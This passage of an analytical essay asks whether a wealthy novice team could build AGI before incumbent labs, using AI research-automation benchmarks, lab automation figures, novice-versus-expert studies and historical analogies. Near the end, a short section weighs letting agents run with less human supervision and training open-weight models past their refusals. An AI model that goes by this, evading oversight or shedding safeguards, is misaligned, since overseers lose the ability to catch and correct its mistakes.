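Here s is the worse of the expert's and the model's final scores, and C is the chip time each needed to reach it, counted as the full 40-hour budget for whichever did worse. If the model takes 20 hours to reach the expert's final score, m is 40/20 = 2. If the expert takes 10 hours to reach the model's final score, m is 10/40 = 0.25. Jaffe and Sherburn gave each model six attempts per task and took the geometric mean within each task, then across tasks. They compared the newest models with Claude Opus 5.0 and converted the results, because a direct comparison with the expert gives a model no credit for going beyond the expert's best score.

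Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3 (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37), compared with 0.03 for GPT-4, released in 2023. The best models' multiplier had doubled every 3.0 months since December 2025 and every 14 months before that. An attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, while an expert's cost $9,123, mostly in wages. The quality of the final results doubled more slowly, every 14.6 months throughout, so the recent acceleration is in how soon models reach a good result.

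This is the strongest support for the claim from any recent experiment. Nobody with research experience helped Opus 5.5 once a task had begun, so a novice with the same task and a few hundred dollars could presumably have got the same result. More money might buy even better judgement. When Jaffe and Sherburn made Opus 5.0 keep thinking while its experiments ran, it became 1.38 times as efficient for 53% more money, although the interval (0.86 to 2.18) includes no gain.

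### What somebody still has to decide

A novice team would start with the aim of building AGI, not with one of these tasks, and would have to break that aim down into problems a model could work on. Jaffe and Sherburn spent about 30 hours designing and building each task. They also deliberately made progress easy to measure, whereas in real research choosing a measure is often part of the problem.

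To test how much this matters, they hid the scoring method for four tasks, and Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With only four tasks, the drop isn't statistically significant, and the comparison puts the model at a disadvantage because the experts had known how they would be scored. But the result suggests that models lose a good part of their advantage when nobody tells them exactly what to improve.

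The tasks also use very little compute. Forty hours on one H100 is less than a millionth of the 53 million chip-hours estimated earlier for a run the size of GPT-5. A model that does well at this scale may not predict problems like the one Moonshot had with Muon, which appeared only as Moonshot's models grew.

Some of the models' habits would be expensive on a large cluster. In the transcripts that Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, the strongest experts began by measuring how much results varied between identical runs, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check the result, so it was more likely to mistake luck for progress. It also rarely abandoned an idea while an experiment was running.

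The models didn't invent anything either. Jaffe and Sherburn had an AI model classify 540 of the final submissions by originality. It found no component that was new to the literature, even in the experts' submissions, 72% of which simply combined published methods. An outsider team would also be combining published methods if premise 1 is true and existing methods are enough.

The evidence on choosing problems is less favourable to AI. *IdeaTaste* (2026) had AI agents read a collection of papers and write more than 90,000 research proposals, then compared these with papers that human scientists published in 2026 citing the same collection. The agents matched far fewer of the human ideas than a human community would, and making the group of agents up to 17 times larger didn't close the gap. The agents were better at finding a promising direction than at turning it into a concrete approach.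 The comparison is a little unfair to them because it counts a good idea that no human pursued as a miss.

Anthropic has a smaller test, TASTE, in which a model repeatedly chooses between two proposals for AI safety research. Anthropic estimates that human researchers agree with the benchmark's answers 77% of the time. Claude Fable 5 agreed 60% of the time at its highest effort setting, compared with 50% for guessing.

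### How much research AI does at the leading companies

Anthropic said in a securities filing that Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September 2026. But Redwood Research guessed in October 2025 that a 90% share would make engineers less than twice as productive, because AI makes it easy to produce a lot of code with little value. Anthropic said in its August 2026 risk report that AI had made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs of* (2026).

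The company also estimated that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) describes the method:

- Anthropic collected about 15,000 model-development tasks from July's work records, Slack messages and other documents.
- It grouped them into a hierarchy of 542 entries, 378 of them at the most detailed level.
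- Claude investigated how staff carried out each kind of task and how much AI contributed.
- A separate copy of Claude graded the level of automation on a scale from Epoch AI, which runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy.

One level below full autonomy, an AI does most of a task from a general instruction while people only supervise. Claude wasn't fully autonomous in any of the work measured, but it at least collaborated in more than 90% of it.

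The estimate relies on Claude to judge its own contribution, and on written records that may omit conversations in which people decided what to work on. Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators check such figures, according to *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. The change since February is probably more reliable than the 26% figure, though that change also depends on consistent grading.

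OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's agents complete tasks alone. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 35% of those that involved launching them. The monitoring result matters for an outsider team because noticing that a run has gone wrong is one of the skills it would lack. However, researchers chose which tasks to give the agents, so part of the improvement since March may come from choosing more suitable ones.

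A novice may also struggle to recognise the failures. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct. OpenAI's researchers can fix them because they know what a correct result should look like.

People still supply most of the important ideas. According to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026), OpenAI's pretraining researchers credited people with every central idea behind GPT-6 Astra, released in September. They said they developed some ideas for GPT-6.2 Astra, which followed two months later, in conversation with Codex, the company's coding agent. One researcher said their main idea worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Another had no confidence that people would keep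 their advantage in ideas for long.

### Novices and experts with the same tools

All these people were already AI researchers. Testing the claim would require an experiment that compares how novices and experts do on the same machine-learning research with the same AI tools. Nobody seems to have published one.

The closest large study is Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), which analysed about 400,000 sessions by 235,000 people using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Claude read each transcript and rated the user's expertise in that task. A session counted as a verified success only if there was firm evidence, such as passing tests.

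| Outcome | Novices | Intermediate users to experts |
|---|---|---|
| Verified success | 15% | 28–33% |
| At least partial success | 77% | 91–92% |
| At least partial success after running into trouble | 60% | 80–81% |

Most of the benefit came from moving from novice to intermediate, so an outsider team might need only a working grasp of AI research to use these tools nearly as well as an expert, which helps premise 4. But knowledge of the subject mattered much more than a background in programming. In sessions that produced code, the verified success rate was 34% for people with software jobs and 29% for people in other jobs. Excellent programmers from another industry would therefore have the less useful kind of experience.

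The study can't settle the question, because it wasn't an experiment and didn't focus on machine learning. Claude also rated users' expertise from the same transcripts it used to judge success, so a session that went badly may have made the user look like a novice.

*(Im)Paired Programming* (2026), a study of 59 computer science students, found that coding agents hid differences in the students' background skill. But students who used agents understood their code less well, which made the code harder to extend. That would be a problem for an AGI project, which would have to extend its code for years.

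*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* found that novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet, and that they beat experts on several benchmarks. But the experts also had only the internet, so the study doesn't show what experience adds when everyone has AI. The models often did better alone than when novices used them, which suggests that novices sometimes overruled good advice or asked for the wrong things.

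Other results are mixed. *Not Everyone Wins with LLMs* (2025) cites one study in which programming experience clearly helped people use AI, one in which it made no significant difference and one in which AI made experts perform worse. The randomised trial in *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) did include machine-learning papers, which participants tried to reproduce with and without agents. It had only five participants, all co-authors, and it didn't compare novices with experts.

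Experiments of this kind are getting harder to run. METR (2026), a non-profit that measures AI capabilities, found that many developers now refuse to join a study in which they might have to work without AI. An experiment to test the claim would avoid this problem, because everyone in it would use AI. Researchers could adapt TasteVal to compare novices directing Opus 5.5, experts directing Opus 5.5, and Opus 5.5 working alone. They should hide the scoring method, since experience seems most likely to help with deciding what to measure.

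### Incumbents have the same tools

If that experiment found no difference between novices and experts, the outsider team would lose its main handicap. But OpenAI, Google and Anthropic would have the same AI systems to do research, and more chips for them to use. If a group's chances depend on its understanding multiplied by its compute, and everyone can rent the same understanding, then groups differ only in compute. A rich outsider could then compete better with neolabs such as Discovery Loop, whose founders' experience would be worth less, but it would still have to outspend the incumbents.

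An outsider with billions could afford AI agents to do the research. OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day in October 2026, at the prices OpenAI charges customers. For a hundred people, that would come to about $88 million a year. At the 90th percentile, researchers used $23,000 worth a day, or about $840 million a year for a hundred people. The outsider would have to pay these prices, while OpenAI only has to cover its own costs. The experiments would cost much more than the agents, and the incumbents already work on a huge scale. Soni's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next* reports that Anthropic had about 30,000 agents on its main internal research platform at any one time in August.

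Incumbents also use their best models before anyone else can. If the compute multiplier doubles every three months, a team whose model is three months older needs twice as much compute to get the same experimental results. At the ends of the interval for the doubling time, 1.7 and 5.0 months, the team needs 3.4 and 1.5 times as much, respectively. A model's age evidently matters to users. In an OpenAI survey described by Infobae, 27 of 28 researchers preferred the newest internal model to a mid-career human engineer plus a model from 2024.

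An early lead could grow if each model helps to build the next one. Jaffe and Sherburn put their trend into a forecasting model in which better research taste alone can make progress keep accelerating. This raised the probability of such acceleration from 51% to 88% and moved the median date for superintelligence from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call these figures naive extrapolations, because the results depend on small experiments on one chip being a good guide to frontier research. But if the feedback is anywhere near that strong, the leaders could move further ahead while a newcomer tries to catch up.

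The less a team knows about AI research, the more of that research its AI system has to do. A system that could choose the problems, run the experiments, train the model and notice its own mistakes would already be close to AGI, and an established AI developer would probably have built it. Novices could use that system to build AGI, but they would have little time to do so before its developer did.

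### Open weights and one-sided pauses

Strong open-weight models would reduce the incumbents' advantage. A company that rents out a model can withdraw it or limit what it does, and both Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 refused one of TasteVal's eight tasks. An outsider could run an open-weight model on its own chips and train it to cooperate. But such models are still some months behind the frontier. Even one that matched the best private models wouldn't give an outsider an advantage, because the incumbents could download it too.

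An outsider might be more willing to let agents work without supervision. OpenAI says development should depend on keeping humans in control, and a less cautious team could save the time staff spend on reviews. It probably wouldn't save much by removing automatic checks, because Anthropic's system blocked only about one in 47,000 agent decisions. With less supervision, the team would have fewer chances to catch the kinds of mistakes that OpenAI's researchers have to correct.

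A pause that applied only to the leaders would help an outsider more, especially if the leaders could keep selling their existing models. The outsider could then rent nearly the best research judgement in the world while its own compute caught up. A short pause wouldn't be enough, because by the earlier calculation an outsider might need more than a year to catch up. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI stopped some of its reinforcement learning in 2026 after a security incident, but only for about two weeks.

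If the pause stopped only large training runs, the leaders' agents could keep testing ideas on small models, and the leaders could use what they learned as soon as the pause ended. Anthropic wants any coordinated slowdown to include a way to check that nobody is secretly using it to get ahead. An outsider team buying enough chips to build AGI would be an obvious target for those checks.

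## Outsiders in other technologies

People who expect a newcomer to beat the experts in AI often cite other fields where this has happened. In the forum thread about the laptop in Wellington, one participant argued that well-paid specialists don't always have the winning idea first, since Yahoo lost its lead in web search to Google and Lockheed Martin didn't develop the first commercially successful reusable rocket. The objector replied that almost any good idea can support a start-up, whereas AGI is one narrow target. The participant answered that the question was who would build AGI, assuming somebody does, and that Google's ranking method and reusable rockets weren't obvious beforehand either. The participant added that a newcomer should have less to learn in AGI than in rocketry, because AGI has less established theory.

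That answer is reasonable, but its examples don't match the claim about rich novices. Larry Page and Sergey Brin were doctoral students in computer science at Stanford when they developed PageRank, an algorithm that ranks web pages by the links pointing to them. They had more in common with the founders of a neolab than with rich novices. The table compares them with four other teams.

| Team | Money | What its technical leaders knew at the start | Specialists it hired | Methods |
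|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google (web search) | Private investors | Computer science | Many | New algorithm |
| SpaceX | Elon Musk's fortune, then venture capital | Rocket engines | Many | Mostly known, with improvements |
| Samuel Langley | About $100,000 in grants | Aerodynamics | An engineer and craftsmen | His own small design, enlarged |
| Wright brothers | Their own savings | Bicycles | None from aviation | New control system |
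| DeepMind (proteins) | Google | Machine learning | A few protein scientists | New algorithms |

### SpaceX and its rocket engineers

Musk is the best example of a rich newcomer. He made his money from internet companies and had never worked in aerospace, but he looked for people who had. *History of SpaceX* describes how he approached the rocket engineer Tom Mueller in early 2002, when he was first recruiting. Mueller had designed engines at the aerospace company TRW, and he then led propulsion at SpaceX. *SpaceX Hires Bizdev VP* (socalTECH, 2009) reports that the company had more than 620 employees and was hiring a former president of Sea Launch, another launch company, to find customers.

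Some of SpaceX's early engineers came from outside rocketry. Berger's *Liftoff* describes Hans Koenigsmann, who had no experience with rockets but had worked on controlling small satellites and expected guiding a rocket to be similar. His move worked out well, but he joined colleagues who already knew about engines.

SpaceX is the closest of the five to the formula of money plus existing methods. It mostly improved on known technology, though it did have to design its own machine to weld the alloy for its Falcon 9 rocket. But it didn't reach orbit until 2008, with its small Falcon 1 rocket, 51 years after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik. SpaceX was the first to land and reuse the boosters of orbital rockets, although by its first landing, in December 2015, it was an established launch company with 13 years of experience.

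Musk began with the smallest useful orbital rocket because a larger one might have failed and bankrupted the company. Falcon 1's first three launches did fail. SpaceX could survive a slow start because the established launch companies weren't racing to build the same thing. But an AI newcomer that spent six years on small models would find that the leading models had improved a great deal.

### The Wright brothers and Samuel Langley

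Langley, the head of the Smithsonian Institution, had far more money and experience than the Wrights. He had worked on aerodynamics for 17 years, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Aerodrome Fraud*, and had flown large, unpiloted powered models. After one flew nearly 4,700 feet in 1896, he believed he could soon build a piloted machine if he had the resources, the Linda Hall Library reports.

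The War Department gave Langley $50,000, and the Smithsonian contributed a similar sum, according to Mississippi State University. By late 1900 he employed a chief engineer, seven machinists and three carpenters, according to Financial History (2017). The team built an excellent 52-horsepower engine, but Langley spent almost half his funds on a houseboat with a catapult to launch the aircraft, and the pilot had no means of steering. The aircraft fell into the Potomac River twice in late 1903. Nine days after the second crash, the Wright brothers flew for up to 59 seconds in an aircraft that cost them about $1,000.

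That last figure comes from FEE, a free-market organisation with an interest in contrasting private thrift with public waste. It covers only the aircraft, not the brothers' labour, while Langley's $100,000 also had to pay for staff and a boat. Even if the Wrights' true costs were ten times higher, Langley would still have had ten times as much to spend.

Langley wasn't an outsider, but his plan resembled the one in the claim. His design worked at a small scale, and he spent money on a bigger version. The Wrights concentrated on balance and control, which he had neglected. Our American Stories' *How the Wright Brothers Beat the World to the Sky* credits their understanding of both to their work on bicycles. They learned to steer by twisting the wings, practised with gliders for three years, and tested wing shapes in a homemade wind tunnel before they built a powered aircraft. They were poor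 outsiders with new ideas, and their experiments were cheap enough to repeat many times.

Defenders of the claim can reply that AI scales more predictably than aircraft do. Doubling every dimension of an aircraft gives its wings four times the area but makes it roughly eight times as heavy, so the larger aircraft may break or fall even if the smaller one flew. Scaling laws for language models have held over much larger increases in scale. Langley's failure is a warning about AGI only if AGI needs something that more compute doesn't provide, as a piloted aircraft needed steering.

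After Langley's failure, the War Department concluded that a practical aircraft would still take experts years of constant work. Forecasters who give unknown teams little chance of building the first AGI could be wrong in the same way. They would most likely be wrong if AGI turned out to be cheap to build, since poor newcomers are easier to overlook than rich ones.

### DeepMind and protein structure

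A protein is a chain of small molecules that folds into a particular shape. Every two years, a contest called CASP tests how well researchers can predict these shapes from the sequence of molecules. Its main score, from 0 to 100, is roughly the percentage of the protein that the prediction gets right.

DeepMind first entered CASP, the protein structure prediction contest, in 2018 and won the category for new kinds of fold. AlQuraishi (2018), who also competed, called it "a complete outsider to the field" in *AlphaFold @ CASP13*. He estimated that the winning score had improved about 1.8 times as much as it usually did between contests. DeepMind's team of about ten, mainly machine learning experts, beat dozens of academic groups. Drug companies, which had much more reason to care about proteins, had hardly tried.

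DeepMind also had a rich owner. *Inside DeepMind's four-year mission to solve one of biology's greatest challenges* (Williams, 2020) reports that DeepMind lost $572 million in 2018. When John Jumper joined its protein project in 2017, he was one of only two members with what he called a "bio background". He told Williams that his colleagues, physicists and computer scientists, had mostly become structural biologists after working on the problem for a year or more. This supports premise 4 because it shows that able people can learn a good deal of a new science quickly.

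They had expert help, though. Jumper had simulated proteins at the research company D. E. Shaw Research and during his doctorate, according to the Royal Society's *Dr John Jumper FRS*. Senior, Evans and colleagues' *Protein structure prediction using multiple deep neural networks*, which describes the 2018 system, lists David Jones as a co-author. The Royal Society's *Professor David Jones FRS* credits him with the first protein threading method, a way of fitting a new sequence to known structures.

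The 2018 system built on about seven years of academic work. Biologists had found that two positions in a protein that tend to mutate together during evolution are probably close together in the folded shape. Earlier programs used this to predict which pairs of positions touch. DeepMind's network estimated how likely each possible distance was for every pair, and a second program then adjusted the shape to fit those estimates as well as possible. AlQuraishi attributed about half the improvement to such ideas and half to the engineering of the network.

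DeepMind redesigned AlphaFold for the 2020 CASP competition. AlQuraishi reports in *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14* that the new system's median score was 92.4 and that it did best on 88 of 97 targets. He hadn't expected most predictions to score above 90 until the late 2020s. Training took 128 of Google's AI chips several weeks, which was a lot of computing for a university but very little for Google.

Jumper told Science Friday that the team had developed "massively more accurate algorithms from the same data". In a talk excerpted in *John Jumper* (2025), he said that the research had been worth 100 times as much data, because the new system, trained on 1% of the data, was at least as accurate as its predecessor. DeepMind thus succeeded with better algorithms rather than more data, the opposite of what the claim proposes.

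DeepMind was new to predicting protein structure, but it was expert in machine learning. By the late 2010s, in AlQuraishi's view, the problem had become almost entirely a machine-learning one. Machine learning is also the main method for building AGI, and an outsider team would have no research experience in it.

The analogy would favour novices more if AGI became mainly a different kind of problem, such as keeping enormous computer systems running. Engineers from a cloud-computing company might then be in the position DeepMind was in. Christiano's remark that most of the work is engineering gives this idea some support, but Google and the other incumbents already employ many such engineers.

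### New teams in chip design

Newcomers do badly at designing high-performance microprocessors. In *Why hardware development is hard*, the engineer Dan Luu says that successful chip start-ups often have a core team that has worked together for decades. He knew of several others that raised tens or hundreds of millions of dollars but relied on people with new doctorates or only a few years' experience, and all of them failed.

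He compares his former employer with a rival founded at about the same time. Both were designing chips that could run the same software as Intel's.

| | Luu's former employer | Its rival |
|---|---|---|
| Core hardware engineers | Veterans who had worked together | No such core team |
| Time to a working chip | About 2 years | 5 years |
| Funding by then | $15 million | Over $250 million |
| Relative team size | 1 | 4 |
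| Relative chip size | 1 | 1.5 |

The rival's chip also performed worse, and the company went under after spending $969 million. This is one engineer's account of a competitor, and the comparison isn't quite fair, because the rival had originally attempted a harder design. Luu also says only that the rival's engineers lacked a core of veterans who had worked together, not that they were novices. But if experienced engineers can fail with many times the money, real novices should expect to do worse.

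Luu's explanation is that hardware mistakes are slow and expensive to correct. A minor bug found once a chip is in production takes three months and millions of dollars to fix, while a fundamental design flaw takes five years and hundreds of millions. At that rate, a designer can make only a few big mistakes in a career, so a start-up can't learn by making its own and needs people who remember earlier ones.

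Even detailed written instructions may leave out tacit knowledge that builders need. Luu repeats a story he had heard about South Korea's first attempts at shipbuilding. The builders followed detailed Scottish plans for making a ship in two halves, but the halves didn't quite fit together. South Korea succeeded only after foreign companies came and showed its workers how to do it.

### Is a training run like a chip?

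Luu originally contrasted hardware with software, where programmers can correct small errors almost immediately. His examples included machine learning, because any programmer could take an online course in neural networks and start using the latest techniques. In 2021 he wrote that he had been too optimistic about software, and that building good infrastructure, the systems other programs depend on, required as much experience as building good hardware. Companies that gave this work to clever graduates had ended up with unreliable, expensive systems, and survived because customers wanted their products anyway.

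Large training runs depend on this kind of infrastructure, and mistakes in them can cost as much as mistakes in chip design. A team that discovered a serious flaw at the end of the GPT-5-sized run described earlier could lose the run's entire cost, about $156 million. But it would lose much less time than the five years a chip designer loses to a fundamentally flawed chip, because the run's 53 million chip-hours would take about 22 days on 100,000 H100s or 110 days on 20,000.

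Engineers can also catch many training mistakes with small test models and undo others by returning to a saved copy, although the SmolLM3 team still had to restart training. Chip designers can simulate their designs too, but they can't undo a mistake in a chip that a factory has already made.

A training run is therefore somewhere between an ordinary program and a microprocessor. A team with ten billion dollars could pay for several complete failures and learn from each, which makes it more likely to build AGI eventually than Luu's account of chips would suggest. Being first would be harder, because three failed runs on 20,000 chips would take 330 days, not counting the time needed to find the faults. The data centre is much more like a chip, since it takes about two years to build and xAI couldn't easily correct its choice of hardware at Colossus 1.

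### Contests that anyone can enter

Case studies are easy to cherry-pick, so larger samples are useful. The best-known study in favour of outsiders is *Marginality and Problem-Solving Effectiveness in Broadcast Search* (Jeppesen and Lakhani, 2010). It examined 166 scientific problems that 26 companies had posted on InnoCentive, a website where anyone could submit a solution for a prize averaging about $30,000. The companies' own scientists had already tried and failed to solve most of the problems. Outsiders solved 49 of the 166.

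Of the 993 people who submitted solutions, 320, including 39 winners, completed a survey. They rated how far the problem was from their own expertise, from 1 (inside their field) to 7 (outside it). Jeppesen and Lakhani used a two-stage statistical model to account for people choosing which problems to attempt. Each step away from the solver's field raised the chance of winning by 3.3% (standard error 1.7, giving an approximate 95% interval of zero to 6.6%). The effect was no longer statistically significant when they excluded people who had worked in teams.

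The people in the study were outsiders to a particular problem, not to research. About 65% had doctorates, and the average distance was only 2.9 on the seven-point scale. Nearly three-quarters of the winners built at least partly on existing solutions, their own or other people's. A protein crystallographer used methods common in her field to explain a toxicology result that one company couldn't. Jeppesen and Lakhani warn against extending the finding to people from very distant fields, who may have decided not to enter because they had nothing useful to offer.

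They also discuss the longitude prize, for which the British Parliament offered up to £20,000 in 1714 for a way to find longitude at sea. Isaac Newton expected the answer to come from astronomy, but John Harrison, a carpenter and clockmaker, solved the problem with an accurate clock. Like DeepMind, he came from outside the expected field but was an expert in the methods that worked.

An AGI team has to find its own problems and make all the solutions work together, whereas the companies on InnoCentive had already separated a small problem from a larger project and written down what would count as a solution. An outsider team would also compete against incumbents whose methods are still improving. On InnoCentive, the companies' scientists had usually tried and failed to solve the problem before anyone else entered.

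Cost matters even more. An open contest works because many people can try cheaply and the sponsor needs only one good answer. If 100 people each have an independent 2% chance, the chance that at least one succeeds is 87%. If each attempt costs ten billion dollars and only five teams can afford it, that chance falls to about 10%. Even on InnoCentive, people were less likely to submit a solution when they had to show that it worked in practice, which often required equipment, than when a written proposal was enough.

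### When researchers change fields

Researchers who move into a new field usually do worse, at least by the standard measures. Hill, Yin and colleagues found that the impact of new work falls steeply the further researchers move from their earlier work. Their main analysis covered 25.8 million scientific papers and 1.7 million American patents, according to Nature Asia. This "pivot penalty" is compatible with the InnoCentive result, because a contest attracts people who already suspect their methods will suit the problem.

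The first AGI would be an extreme case, and outsiders could do worse on average but still produce more of the very best work if their results varied more. *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (2026) tested this possibility among doctoral students. Those who had changed discipline were less likely to graduate and no more likely to achieve exceptional publication or citation impact. Applicants who wanted to change discipline were also less likely to be admitted, but a recommendation from someone who published in the new discipline seemed to remove about three-quarters of that disadvantage.
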